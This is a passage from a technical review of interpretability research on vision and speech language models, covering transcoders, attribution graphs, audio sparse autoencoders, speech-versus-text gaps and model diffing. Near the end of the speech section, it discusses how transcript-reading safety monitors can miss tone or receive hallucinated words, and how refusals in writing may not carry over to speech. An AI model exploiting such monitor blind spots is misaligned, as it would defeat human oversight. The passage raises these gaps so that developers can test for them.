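| Training the transcoders (8 GPUs for about 60 hours) | 480 | once per model |
| Encoder maps for 28,000 images | 2 | once |
| Computing an attribution graph (20 minutes) | 0.33 | each prompt |
| Finding what activates about 1,000 features | 20 | each graph |

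Preparing features for labelling takes about 98% of the compute for each new graph. After 24 graphs, this preparation has used as much compute as training the transcoders. Saving the results for features that recur would lower the average per graph. At the same rate, preparing all 5.6 million features would take about 111,000 GPU-hours, although processing many features together should take less. These figures exclude the time people spend naming and grouping features, which the paper doesn't quantify.

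Images are an inefficient source of examples. A paragraph of a few hundred words can provide hundreds of useful activations, each with a readable context. A photograph uses 256 tokens, but Yang and colleagues note that in a bad case it may reveal no more about a feature than a single word does.

For larger models, training costs rise quickly. With expansion factor $E$, width $d$ and $L$ layers, a set of transcoders has roughly

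$$P \approx 2\,E\,L\,d^2$$

parameters. For Gemma 3 4B this comes to 28.5 billion, about seven times the size of the model. Doubling both the width and the number of layers would multiply the figure by eight, before any increase in training data.

Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers, need even more parameters for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one takes 210 H100-hours for a text model with 2 billion parameters and 3,844 for a model with 9 billion. That is 18 times as many hours for a model 4.5 times as large, partly because they assume more features and more data for the larger model. If the trend continued, a 27-billion-parameter model would need around 32,000 H100-hours.

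A well-funded laboratory can afford to train transcoders for every layer of a model, and other researchers can reuse them. *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes free transcoders for every layer of Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. Anyone using these transcoders on photographs should first check how well they reconstruct the MLP outputs at visual tokens.

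Labelling is harder to share, because each new prompt can activate features that nobody has labelled. The number of nodes also grows with image resolution. Gemma 4 31B uses up to 1,120 visual tokens for an image, more than four times as many as Gemma 3. For large multimodal models, labour is likely to limit circuit tracing more than computing the graphs.

### The same task as an image and as text

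Circuits for single prompts can't show whether a model generally handles pictures and words in the same way. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) compared circuits for whole tasks instead. It tested Qwen2-7B-VL, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B on five tasks, each with a text version and an image version. In the counting task, for example, the model was given either a list such as "book tree book cup" or a picture of the same objects, and was then asked how many there were of one kind. The other tasks covered arithmetic, the order of coloured objects, facts about people and landmarks, and the mood of a scene.

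Their circuits consist of attention heads and individual MLP neurons, so they needed no transcoders or labels. They estimated how much each component affected the answer, then kept the smallest set of top-scoring components that had a faithfulness of over 80%. Averaged over prompts, faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{D_{\text{circuit}} - D_{\text{none}}}{D_{\text{full}} - D_{\text{none}}}$$

where $D$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a wrong one. $D_{\text{full}}$ comes from the intact model. For $D_{\text{circuit}}$, the researchers replaced the activations of everything outside the circuit with those from a prompt with a different answer, and for $D_{\text{none}}$ they replaced everything. If the three values are 5, 4.2 and 1, faithfulness is 3.2/4, or 80%.

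The image and text circuits for a task had an average overlap in components of only 18%, where 0% is the overlap expected by chance and 100% means the circuits are identical. The researchers also swapped parts between the two circuits to test whether the parts did the same job.

| Part of the prompt | Shared components | Faithfulness after an exchange |
|---|---|---|
| The image, or the text that replaces it | almost none | no better than with random components |
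| The question | 12% | nearly unchanged |
| The last token, where the answer forms | 38% | nearly unchanged |

The models seem to process the question and form the answer in equivalent ways for the written and pictured versions, even though the components differ. They process the image itself differently from the text. Gemma 3's language model learned from images during pretraining, but its circuits were still largely separate, so joint training doesn't guarantee shared circuits. A researcher who has found a circuit for a written question would still have to trace one for the pictured version.

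The overlap figures probably exaggerate how separate the circuits are. The selection of components is noisy, so even two circuits for the same written task would overlap by less than 100% if they were found from different sets of prompts. That overlap would be a fairer upper limit than 100%.

Models were usually more accurate on the text version. Gemma-3-12B counted correctly 89.3% of the time from a list and 73.4% from a picture. Pixtral-12B, however, was better with pictures on two of the five tasks. Nikankin and colleagues suspected that visual tokens come to resemble the matching text too late for the rest of the model to benefit. To test this, they copied the visual tokens' activations from a later layer into an earlier one and let the model continue. This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on the image tasks by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the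 gap with the text versions.

The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. Extra processing could also help regardless of resemblance to text. To check this, they back-patched the text versions, which gave smaller gains in roughly 79% of cases.

Their explanation also depends on comparing visual tokens with text at the same layer. Krojer and colleagues found that early visual tokens often match text from much later layers. Low similarity at the same layer can therefore mean that a visual token resembles text from a later layer, not that it doesn't resemble text at all. The improvement from back-patching is evidence that later visual activations are more useful, but the reason is less certain.

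### Looking for hallucinations in the shape of a graph

If graphs for wrong answers had a recognizable shape, researchers might be able to detect errors without labelling thousands of features. In May 2026, Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues tried this on Gemma 3 4B in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*. They trained smaller transcoders, with 40,960 features per layer. Each layer took about seven hours on one A100, an older GPU, so all 34 would take roughly 240 GPU-hours.

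They first checked whether attributions identified the right parts of an image. For a word in a caption, they found the ten patches with the highest attribution, set them to zero and measured how far the word's probability fell. In their examples, patches chosen with transcoders matched the word better than patches chosen with SAEs, and removing them lowered the probability more. The paper shows individual pictures rather than an average over many captions, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

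A control experiment paired unrelated photographs with questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" Removing the top patches made almost no difference. This is a weak test of the attributions, since removing any patches should leave the answers to these questions unchanged. The graphs are better evidence because they contained very few links from the image to the answer.

To study hallucinations, the researchers used 150 answers to questions from HaloQuest, a test designed to provoke false statements about images. GPT-5 labelled 100 as hallucinated and 50 as correct. The researchers then described each graph with five numbers: the average length of its paths, the number of layers the paths crossed, the distance they covered between tokens, how evenly activation was spread over features, and the strongest feature's share.

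A simple classifier using these numbers reached an AUC of 0.68. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a hallucinated answer a higher score than a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. The study's random baseline scored 0.55. Hallucinated answers had slightly shorter token distances (64.5 against 69.6) and slightly more concentrated activation.

This is a modest signal from a small sample. Token distance was the most influential of the five numbers, and it could differ just because some questions or answers were longer. Comparing answers of matched length would show whether the graphs contain anything specific to hallucination. Damianos and colleagues call the result preliminary and don't claim it competes with detectors that use the model's output.

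It is also unclear what counts as a feature in their transcoders. Only 4 of the 40,960 features were active for a single word token, while about half were active for between 21 and 100. Requiring a feature to respond to only one token is very strict, because a good "dog" feature should also respond to "puppy" and "dogs". But 45 features were active for all 2,413 tokens in the sample, and no concept could explain those.

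### What the graphs leave out

Yang and colleagues often found many nearly identical visual features in the same graph. Transcoders trained separately for each layer may produce some of these duplicates, because each has to represent a persistent concept again. Cross-layer transcoders can combine the copies. For a text prompt about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues found that separate transcoders gave a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, which a cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model strengthens the concept step by step, the graph no longer shows those steps.

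Researchers can already try this on the model that Yang and colleagues studied, since Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* includes cross-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) provides software that trains these transcoders and labels their features automatically. Its largest example, on a text model with about a billion parameters, took 17 hours on eight H100s. Automatic labels would reduce the human work, but those for visual features would need checking because the evidence is much harder to interpret.

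Another option is to skip the transcoders and use neurons directly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise", which fits Cammarata's argument that most neurons are already readable. But Ameisen and colleagues found that both kinds of transcoder gave more interpretable units than neurons did at similar accuracy. That comparison used text, and the result could differ for images.

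The encoder is mostly outside the circuit. Yang and colleagues' graphs start from the visual tokens, and the maps meant to show what those tokens represent sometimes miss the relevant region or are too noisy to interpret. The six-finger circuit therefore can't show whether the encoder lost the extra finger.

It is also unclear how far the findings apply to other models. Yang and colleagues studied only one model, with four billion parameters, and suspect that its encoder and the two-way attention between its visual tokens complicate the tracing. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to models that generate images, but each of its graphs explains one feature at one step of generation rather than a whole picture.

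The most serious limitation of attribution graphs for multimodal models may be that they freeze the attention weights. A graph shows what information moved from a visual token to a word, but not why the model attended to that token. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph linked the answer "B" to features for the letter B in the prompt, but didn't show how Claude determined that the date next to that letter was correct. Graphs for questions about pictures have the same problem whenever the difficult part is determining where to look.

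## Interpreting speech and comparing it with the same words in writing

A researcher who wants to name a visual feature can look at the patches that activate it, but speech is a continuous signal without reliable gaps between words, and its meaning is spread unevenly over many audio tokens. *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) cites earlier work on speech encoders that found some slices of a word are more informative than others.

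Speech also contains information that a transcript leaves out. Faisal, Huy and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, give the example of "I'm fine", which means something different in a cheerful voice than in an angry one. The same few audio tokens can reflect the vowel, the pitch, the speaker's identity and the echo of the room. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) studies models that represent prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech) but make too little use of it, a failure with no counterpart in text-only models.

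### Why sound features are harder to label

Researchers interpret a sound feature from audio clips, each with many properties at once, rather than from words they can read. Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much difference this makes in CosyVoice3, a model that reads text aloud. The same small language model processes both the input text and the speech tokens (25 per second), so one SAE can find features for both.

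They sorted the features by whether each one's 20 strongest activations fell mostly on text, mostly on speech, or on a mixture of the two. Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a label for each feature from its five strongest examples, using marked text, one-second clips or both. It then had to use only the label to tell further examples of that feature from examples of other features. At layer 20, the AUC was 0.921 for text features, 0.653 for audio features and 0.558 for mixed ones, where 0.5 is chance.

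These scores depend on the labeller as well as the model. A one-second clip covers 25 speech tokens, or two or three words at an ordinary pace, so Gemini has to guess which sound matters. Many text features respond to a single word such as "British", which is easy to describe. Gemini may also be better at reading than at listening. Koriagin and colleagues warn that using one model for both steps could inflate the scores, because it may repeat its own mistakes.

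Some features were still clear enough to control the output. Raising one labeled "laughter-like vocal events" increased the probability of laughter, according to a separate classifier, from 0.015 to 0.791. Another changed the speaking rate, making the same sentences last an average of 10.57 or 2.75 seconds instead of 3.96. A few mixed features were also clear, including one for the word "middle" in both written instructions and spoken clips. Researchers have looked for this kind of shared feature in images and text, but mixed features made up only 4% of the total at this layer, down from 47% at layer 12.

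### Features in Whisper and HuBERT

*AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, February 2026) applied SAEs to two speech models trained in very different ways. Whisper learned to transcribe and translate from 680,000 hours of labelled audio. HuBERT learned without transcripts by filling in hidden stretches of 60,000 hours of English speech. The researchers trained an SAE on every encoder layer of a small version of each model, using 2,800 hours of speech, music and environmental sound. Each SAE has 6,144 features, with about 50 active at a time.

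They first tested whether the features depended on the random seed. Two features count as the same if they are active on largely the same inputs, measured by

$$\chi(a,b) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of inputs that activate each feature. If one feature is active on 100 inputs, the other on 80, and 60 are common to both, $\chi$ is 60/120, or 0.5. The paper's summary says that over half of the features stay consistent across seeds, but in HuBERT this was true only of the later layers. The share was 7% in layer 1, 48% in layer 7, 70% in layer 10 and 51% in layer 12. A catalogue of early-layer features would therefore depend largely on chance.

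Features from HuBERT hardly ever matched features from Whisper. Of the five layers reported, the one with the most matches had 180 out of 6,144 (3%). Aparin and colleagues attribute this to the models' different training data and objectives, which is plausible, though the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

No single method labelled every kind of feature, so the researchers used several. They searched tagged recordings for features that separated one tag from the rest. This worked for laughter, sighs and sneezes, and moderately well for whispering, but not for breathing or animal sounds. They also averaged the spectrograms of the moments when a feature was active, which revealed two HuBERT features that mark the beginning and end of speech.

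The test for phonemes, the individual sounds of a language, used transcripts aligned in time with the audio. In the last layer, at least one active feature had the correct phoneme label in 92% of Whisper's frames and 89% of HuBERT's. The test is generous because dozens of features can be active in a frame and only one has to be right.

The automatic method joined a feature's active frames into two-second clips, had a captioning model describe them, and had GPT-4o mini summarize the captions. It found features for ringing alarms and chirping birds that the dataset's own tags had missed. But it labelled a feature for the sound "ba" as "a man is speaking". Anyone who read only that label would conclude that the speech model had a general feature for male voices. The captioning model was trained mainly on music and environmental sounds, so its training included little description of phonetic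 detail.

Even a correct label may describe only a small part of how the model represents a sound. Using recordings of five people saying the letters of the alphabet, the researchers removed features, starting with those that best identified the letter A. The letter became almost unrecognizable only after they had removed 1,152 features, or 19%. The other vowels stayed recognizable until the researchers had removed more than 27% of the features. The vowels' representations are therefore partly separate, but each is spread over hundreds of features. In text models, researchers have removed concepts such as gender by deleting only tens of features.

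### Stopping Whisper from transcribing silence

Whisper sometimes writes words for recordings that contain no speech. To reduce this, Aparin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict these errors from SAE features and chose the 100 features with the largest coefficients $\beta_j$. They shifted each one in the direction that made an error less likely:

$$z'_j = z_j - \alpha\,\text{sign}(\beta_j)$$

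At a strength of $\alpha = 1$, the share of non-speech recordings that Whisper treated as speech fell from 37% to 11%, averaged over three datasets, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.5%. At $\alpha = 3$, false detections nearly disappeared, but the word error rate reached 98.4%. Someone who tested only non-speech recordings would have preferred this setting, even though it made the model useless for transcription.

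The test used Whisper's own estimate of whether speech was present, not its transcriptions. A follow-up, *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026), reports how often Whisper hallucinated transcriptions. SAE steering reduced the rate from 72.6% to 14.1% in the small model and from 86.9% to 27.3% in the much bigger large-v3.

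### Retrieved clips, captions and listeners

Unlike the speech encoders Whisper and HuBERT, Qwen2-Audio-7B is a language model that answers questions about sound. Faisal and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on three of its layers with about 118,000 clips. Their method, Audio Retrieve and Describe, first improves the choice of clips used to name each feature.

Earlier work on images chose the examples with the highest average activation. In audio, one brief spike can produce a high average, although a listener would hardly notice the sound that caused it. Faisal and colleagues therefore multiply a feature's mean activation $\mu$ over a clip by its coverage $c$, the share of tokens on which it is active:

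$$r = \mu \cdot c$$

Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one of a clip's ten tokens and zero on the rest. Its mean is 1.0 and its coverage is 0.1, so $r$ is 0.1. In another clip it has a strength of 1 on eight of ten tokens, so $r$ is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The mean alone would select the first clip, while the new score selects the second. The new score suits sustained sounds such as rain. It probably works less well for a feature that detects a click or the consonant "k", because a brief sound covers little of a clip.

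The method keeps the 5,000 features whose top clips are most alike and takes four clips for each. An audio model captions the clips, and a language model names each feature by summarizing what its captions have in common. The researchers compared these names with the categories in FSD50K, a collection of labelled sounds. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60, compared with 0.45 for coverage alone, 0.42 for mean activation alone and 0.08 for the model's original activations without an SAE.

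Expert listeners then heard the clips for 50 randomly chosen concepts and rated the automatic names from 0 to 5. The average rating was 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names based on the original activations. This is good evidence that the names fit the clips, but the filter had already removed the less coherent features. As with the names for visual features, nobody tested these names on weaker activations.

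For steering, the researchers changed features linked to an emotion or gender and counted how often the model's answer moved to the target.

| Change | Original activations | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral to happy | 13% | 75% |
| Sad to happy | 8% | 68% |
| Happy to angry | 4% | 47% |
| Female to male | 9% | 61% |

The features affect the answers, but they may not represent tone of voice. Faisal and colleagues report their main results for layer 26, late in the language model, where a "happy" feature might just make the word "happy" more likely. A stricter test would use recordings of the same sentence in different tones, like the two versions of "I'm fine", and check whether the feature responds to the tone before the model starts its answer.

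### Measuring the sound instead of describing it

Sounds can also be labelled without captions, by measuring their acoustic properties. In *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders*, Paek, Zang and colleagues (2025) studied systems for generating and compressing audio, and used software to measure pitch, loudness and timbre (represented by brightness). They divided each property into steps and trained linear probes to predict the step from SAE features. The probe weights show which features are associated with a particular step, such as middle C for pitch.

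Probes identified pitch most accurately, choosing the right one of 66 steps 75–87% of the time. With 20 steps each, accuracy was 17–63% for loudness and 17–46% for timbre, depending on the audio encoder and the sparse autoencoder. A near miss counted as an error, so the lower figures don't mean the information was absent. In the music model DiffRhythm, the probes showed that pitch settled first, around generation step 21 of 32, followed by timbre and then loudness.

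This method avoids the "a man is speaking" problem, but only for properties that software can measure, which include pitch but not sarcasm.

### The same question in speech and in writing

Comparing spoken and written versions of the same question avoids much of the labelling problem. If only the words matter, both versions should lead to the same answer, and a researcher can look for the layer where the model's processing of them diverges without naming any features. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, ran this test on four models using synthetic speech, and all four were less accurate on the spoken version.

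Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 73.5% on written questions and 70.2% on spoken ones in SpeechMMLU, a test of general knowledge. The gap was much larger on a set of reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, where it scored 72.7% in writing and 59.9% in speech. Most of this larger gap came from one task, in which the model works out who is telling the truth from a chain of statements. Accuracy on that task fell from 89.6% in writing to 52.0% in speech, about what guessing between two answers would give. There was no gap on questions about following directions.

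To compare activations, the researchers matched stretches of audio tokens to the corresponding text tokens. For each version they made a table of the dot products between all pairs of positions. The similarity measure, called CKA, is in effect the cosine similarity between the two tables after centring:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \tilde{K}, \tilde{L} \rangle}{\lVert \tilde{K} \rVert\,\lVert \tilde{L} \rVert}$$

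where $\tilde{K}$ is the table for speech and $\tilde{L}$ the table for text. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o 2.6, the two versions became similar in the middle layers. The answers still diverged in the last six layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, where the researchers measured the probability of the right answer minus that of its strongest competitor. On the 233 questions that the model answered correctly only in writing, this margin was 0.135 higher for text. On the 107 that it answered correctly only in speech, it was 0.230 higher for speech.

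Hsu and colleagues grouped the questions by outcome, so some difference near the output was inevitable. The contrast with the middle layers is more informative, because the similar activations there would, on their own, have suggested that the model handled the spoken and written versions equally well, which it didn't. The problem in Qwen2-Audio was instead that its speech and text activations never became very similar.

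The cause of the modality gap between speech and text is still uncertain. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) summarizes two earlier explanations: that speech spreads its meaning over a longer sequence, and that speech and text activations have similar directions but different lengths. Correcting the scale alone didn't help. When Hsu and colleagues adjusted the speech activations at the input to have the same means and standard deviations as text, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 46.8%.

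Shortening the sequence by playing the recordings 1.2 times faster helped a little. It corrected the model's spoken-question answers in 61 of the 178 cases where the model had been right only in writing. But overall accuracy rose by just 2.2 points, which suggests that the change also caused new errors. The researchers note that a shortage of reasoning examples in the speech training data could also explain the pattern, and that testing this would require models trained on matched data.

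The comparison reverses when the sound itself matters. On questions where stress, emotion or background noise could be relevant, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the audio than with text alone, although part of that difference came from how the model formatted its answers.

### When sound and picture lead to different answers

*Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (Cho and Park, November 2026) compared audio with images instead of text. Cho and Park gave three omni-modal models the same multiple-choice questions, once with a recording and once with a matching picture. The questions came from two groups in an existing benchmark, "external" and "spatial". The models often answered the two versions differently.

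| Model | Different answers, external (1,350 questions) | Different answers, spatial (465 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 23% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 61% | 54% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 36% | 70% |

Two independent random guesses among four options would differ 75% of the time. The models may therefore have been guessing on at least one version of the spatial questions, rather than reaching different conclusions from good evidence.

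Cho and Park trained a probe to predict which letter the model would choose from the activation $h$ at the answer position. Its weights define three directions, which they call the Answer Subspace. They then removed this part of the activation,

$$r = (I - QQ^{\top})\,h$$

where the columns of $Q$ are the three directions, and trained a second probe to predict from the remainder whether the two answers would differ. It was right 66–73% of the time, where chance is 50%. A probe that used only the Answer Subspace managed 50–65%. They concluded that information about disagreement lies mainly outside the part of the activation that represents the answer.

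That conclusion holds only for linear probes. The Answer Subspace gives the model's letter correctly in at least 93.7% of cases, so reading both letters and comparing them would reveal nearly every disagreement. A linear probe can't make this comparison because it gives each pair of answers a score of the form $f(\text{audio}) + g(\text{image})$. The scores for the pairs AB and BA therefore always have the same sum as those for AA and BB, so the probe can't score both disagreements above both agreements.

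The interventions are more informative. Shifting an activation along the two directions that best predicted disagreement changed at most 5% of answers, about as few as shifting it along random directions. Shifting it by the same number of standard deviations within the Answer Subspace changed 83–100% of answers. When Cho and Park made the Answer Subspace shift for only one version of a question, the two answers differed in 77–100% of cases where they had previously agreed. When they made the same shift for both versions, the answers differed in only 5–25%.

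These effects required a shift of 40 standard deviations, far outside the normal range. At two standard deviations, only 2–11% of answers changed. The effects are also unsurprising, because the shift moves the model's representation of its answer. The experiment shows how someone could create a disagreement, but not why the models disagree on their own. Cho and Park acknowledge that the directions that predict disagreement may partly reflect how difficult a question is. They did not test a remedy.

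### Having the model write down what it hears

An, Kim and colleagues found in *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (October 2026) that models could often describe a sound or picture correctly but still answered questions about it wrongly. When the models were given more types of input, their accuracy on the questions fell, while their descriptions stayed about as good. The test of the descriptions was lenient, since a description needed only one correct key element to pass.

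Their explanation is that sounds and images end up in a form that the model can't easily use when it writes. For each input token $j$, they measured the highest cosine similarity to any token of the response in the last layer:

$$s_j = \max_k \cos(h_j, r_k)$$

Audio and visual tokens generally scored lower than text tokens and received less attention. But irrelevant text inserted into the prompt also scored high, so the score partly reflects whether a token is text rather than how useful it is. An and colleagues do not identify the root cause.

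The remedy is to have the model describe the sound in writing, then answer with access to both the description and the original recording. This raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points across seven models. On speech questions in the OmniBench benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B improved from 39.6% to 52.5%, while ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave 40.0%. The largest model, Qwen3-Omni-30B, improved only from 51.6% to 52.6% overall and became slightly worse on sound events.

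Some of the problem is that the models don't pick up everything in the audio. In one comparison, correct descriptions of the audio raised accuracy by about 13 points, while the models' own descriptions raised it by at most 8. If the models had picked up everything and only failed to use it, their own descriptions should have helped as much as the correct ones. An and colleagues also say that the original sound has to stay in the input. Replacing it with a description did lower Qwen's accuracy from 45.2% to 42.6%, but it raised Gemma's from 24.3% to 29.7%.

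### Relying on text to check a speech model

Research on speech is still well behind research on images. *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models* notes that speech research relies heavily on observation rather than intervention. The SAE studies mostly used small models, and none of the work on speech described here traced a circuit like the ones Yang and colleagues found for photographs. A comparison of speech, writing and pictures together is also missing. Hsu and colleagues compared speech with writing, Nikankin and colleagues compared writing with pictures, and Cho and Park compared recordings with pictures. Giving one model the same questions in all three forms would show whether its processing of spoken and pictured questions goes wrong at the same layers.

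Many checks on speech models use only text, because either the test prompts are written or a monitor reads a transcript. This may be a reasonable shortcut when only the words matter. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found that a literal transcript appears in the activations of speech models and that the models need these text representations to answer. Billa concludes that in most current uses, such a model works like a speech recognizer connected to a language model, and does worse than that combination in heavy noise.

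Even then, written tests can overestimate how well a model handles speech, as the 12.8-point gap on reasoning tasks shows. These studies measured accuracy rather than safety, so it is unclear whether a model that refuses a harmful request in writing would also refuse it when spoken. A developer could find out by repeating a sample of the written tests as audio, varying the voice, accent, tone and level of noise.

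A monitor that reads transcripts may also be given words that nobody said, as Whisper's errors on recordings without speech show, and it misses the speaker's tone. Having the model describe the audio would only partly solve this, because the main prompt that An and colleagues used for descriptions instructs the model to mention tone only if it is "strongly marked", such as shouting or crying. A quietly angry "I'm fine" could still look harmless to the monitor.

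## Finding which training stage produced a feature or behaviour

Most of the methods described so far examine a finished model, whose features could have come from any stage of training. To correct a fault, a developer needs to know which stage caused it. If a model ignores photographs and answers from the wording of the question, the cause might be the original text training, the captions or the later reinforcement learning, and each would need a different correction. Model diffing narrows down the cause by comparing the model's internals before and after a stage.

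### Comparing two copies of a model

The developer saves the weights before and after the stage, then runs both copies on the same inputs, so that any difference in activations comes from the training. An SAE for each copy splits the activations into features. For feature $f$, the developer computes the cosine similarity of the two directions $v_f$ and the change in the average strength $z_f$:

$$c_f = \cos\big(v_f^{(0)}, v_f^{(1)}\big), \qquad \Delta a_f = \mathbb{E}\big[z_f^{(1)}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[z_f^{(0)}\big]$$

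If $c_f$ is near 1 but the strength has changed, the model probably still has the same concept but uses it to a different extent. A low $c_f$ means the direction has moved, and perhaps its meaning has changed too. A feature with no close match in the earlier dictionary may be new, and an earlier feature with no close match in the later dictionary may have vanished. Finally, the developer removes or steers the feature in both copies of the model. If the stage taught the model to rely on the feature, removing it should do more damage in the later copy than in the earlier one.

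The comparison makes sense only if feature 500 in one dictionary corresponds to feature 500 in the other, but separately trained SAEs number their features arbitrarily. To keep the features matched, researchers can start the second SAE as a copy of the first and continue training it on the new activations, or train a single SAE on activations from every checkpoint and then freeze it.

Another option is a crosscoder, which gives each feature one strength and two directions, one for each model. If the direction for the earlier model has zero length, the feature looks new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this can mislead. The sparsity penalty can shrink the earlier model's direction to zero even though that model used the feature. A feature can also look new when the earlier model represented the same thing by combining other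 features, such as "striped" and "lighthouse" for "striped lighthouse".

Crosscoders can also miss a small change. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models. In one test on ten narrowly fine-tuned models, it found the planted change in all ten, while an earlier method found it in six.

### When no earlier checkpoint exists

Researchers who have only the final weights can still compare the model with the language model it started from, if that is public, but the comparison combines the effects of every training stage in between. Selvakumar and colleagues compared models this way, using outputs instead of features, when they looked for an inherited preference for vision.

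Researchers can also compare unrelated models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text. Such a comparison can reveal what one model has and the other lacks, but the two models differ in architecture, data and every training stage, so it can't show which of these is responsible for a given difference.

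If the data and training recipe are public, the best substitute is to rerun the training stage twice, once as published and once without the suspected data. This takes far more compute than training an SAE, but it directly tests whether that data caused the feature or behaviour.

### What visual training changed

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues, 2026) studied three vision-language models: LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B. Each was built from a language model that already had public SAEs. The researchers continued training those SAEs on activations from 50,000 pairs of photographs and questions, counting only the errors at text tokens. Activations at these tokens stay close to those of the original language model but include information that attention brings in from the picture. The results therefore describe changes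 in how the models process words and don't cover features at the visual tokens.

In PaliGemma 2, 96.41% of about 426,000 features kept their direction, 3.36% rotated and 0.23% (971 features) had no close match in the original dictionary. Visual training apparently reused most of the language model's existing features.

However, the method is biased towards that result, because the second SAE starts as a copy of the first and each feature keeps its direction unless training on the new activations changes it. Some of the rotation may also come from the data, since the two SAEs were trained on different kinds of text. Adapting the original SAE to the language model's own activations on the same questions, without photographs, would show how much of the rotation the data explains.

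For most of their analysis, Batra and colleagues used a looser definition of change, calling a feature "adapted" if it was active on visual questions and its cosine similarity was in the lowest quarter. In PaliGemma 2, the cutoff was 0.881, and about 20% of all features qualified. But some features would be in the lowest quarter even if training had changed nothing. When the researchers retrained the SAEs for eight layers with another random seed, the two versions of a feature had an average similarity of 0.93, and about 16% of features were below 0.9. Many "adapted" features may therefore reflect chance. The ten spatial features they studied most closely were more stable, with an average similarity of 0.98.

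To find these, they looked for adapted features that were active more often on questions about spatial relations than on general questions. The features also had to stay active when a neutral prompt, such as "Describe how the items are arranged", replaced the question. They then removed each feature's direction from the text activations at every layer,

$$y \leftarrow y - (y^{\top}v)\,v$$

and measured the change in accuracy on questions about the matching relation. They did this in PaliGemma 2 before and after instruction tuning.

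| Feature's relation | Change before tuning (points) | Change after tuning (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Right side of | −2.1 | −30.6 |
| Close to | −7.5 | −18.3 |
| Ahead of | −10.3 | −10.3 |
| Behind | +1.6 | −8.0 |
| Facing | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Average of all ten | −3.2 | −12.3 |

Removing random features from the tuned model lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points on average, and removing the spatial features barely affected accuracy on general questions about pictures. The tuned model clearly relies on the spatial features. Instruction tuning seems to have increased that reliance for most of them, but the "ahead of" feature mattered just as much before tuning.

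The size of the increase is less certain. The researchers reported the ten features with the largest effects in the tuned model, and features chosen this way will tend to look weaker in any other model. A fairer test would choose half of the features by their effect in the earlier version. That version may also have answered fewer of these questions correctly, which would leave it less accuracy to lose. It already had its image encoder and projector, so the comparison covers only instruction tuning, not visual training as a whole.

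The features also depend less on the image than their selection suggests. When the researchers kept the question but replaced the photograph with a plain grey image, the spatial features lost 8.3% of their activation, compared with 36.8% for features for reading text in images. A "right side of" feature may mostly represent the relation named in the question, which the model needs before it can check the photograph.

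Comparing the two dictionaries was still useful. When the search did not require features to have changed, it found features whose removal lowered spatial accuracy by about 15 points but accuracy on general questions by about 25. An SAE trained from scratch on LLaVA-MORE did no better, as its top ten "spatial" features were active on every test example and removing them had almost no effect.

### Following features through reinforcement learning

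The most detailed study of features during reinforcement learning covers only text models. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one SAE on activations from 13 checkpoints of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it learned to solve mathematics problems. Because all the checkpoints share one SAE, each feature's direction is fixed and only its average strength can change.

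Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed much. The largest change in layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest in layer 6. Features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and formula markup became stronger, while some features for the objects and units in a problem became weaker.

This pattern fits the reward, which required a correct answer inside particular tags. The researchers scored answers with and without the tag requirement, then added the strengthened features to the original model to see whether this had the same effect as training.

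| Model | Correct and in the required format | Correct in any format | Used the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Most of the apparent improvement was in how the model formatted its answers. Training for 2,000 more steps did add some ability, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% when correct answers in any format were counted.

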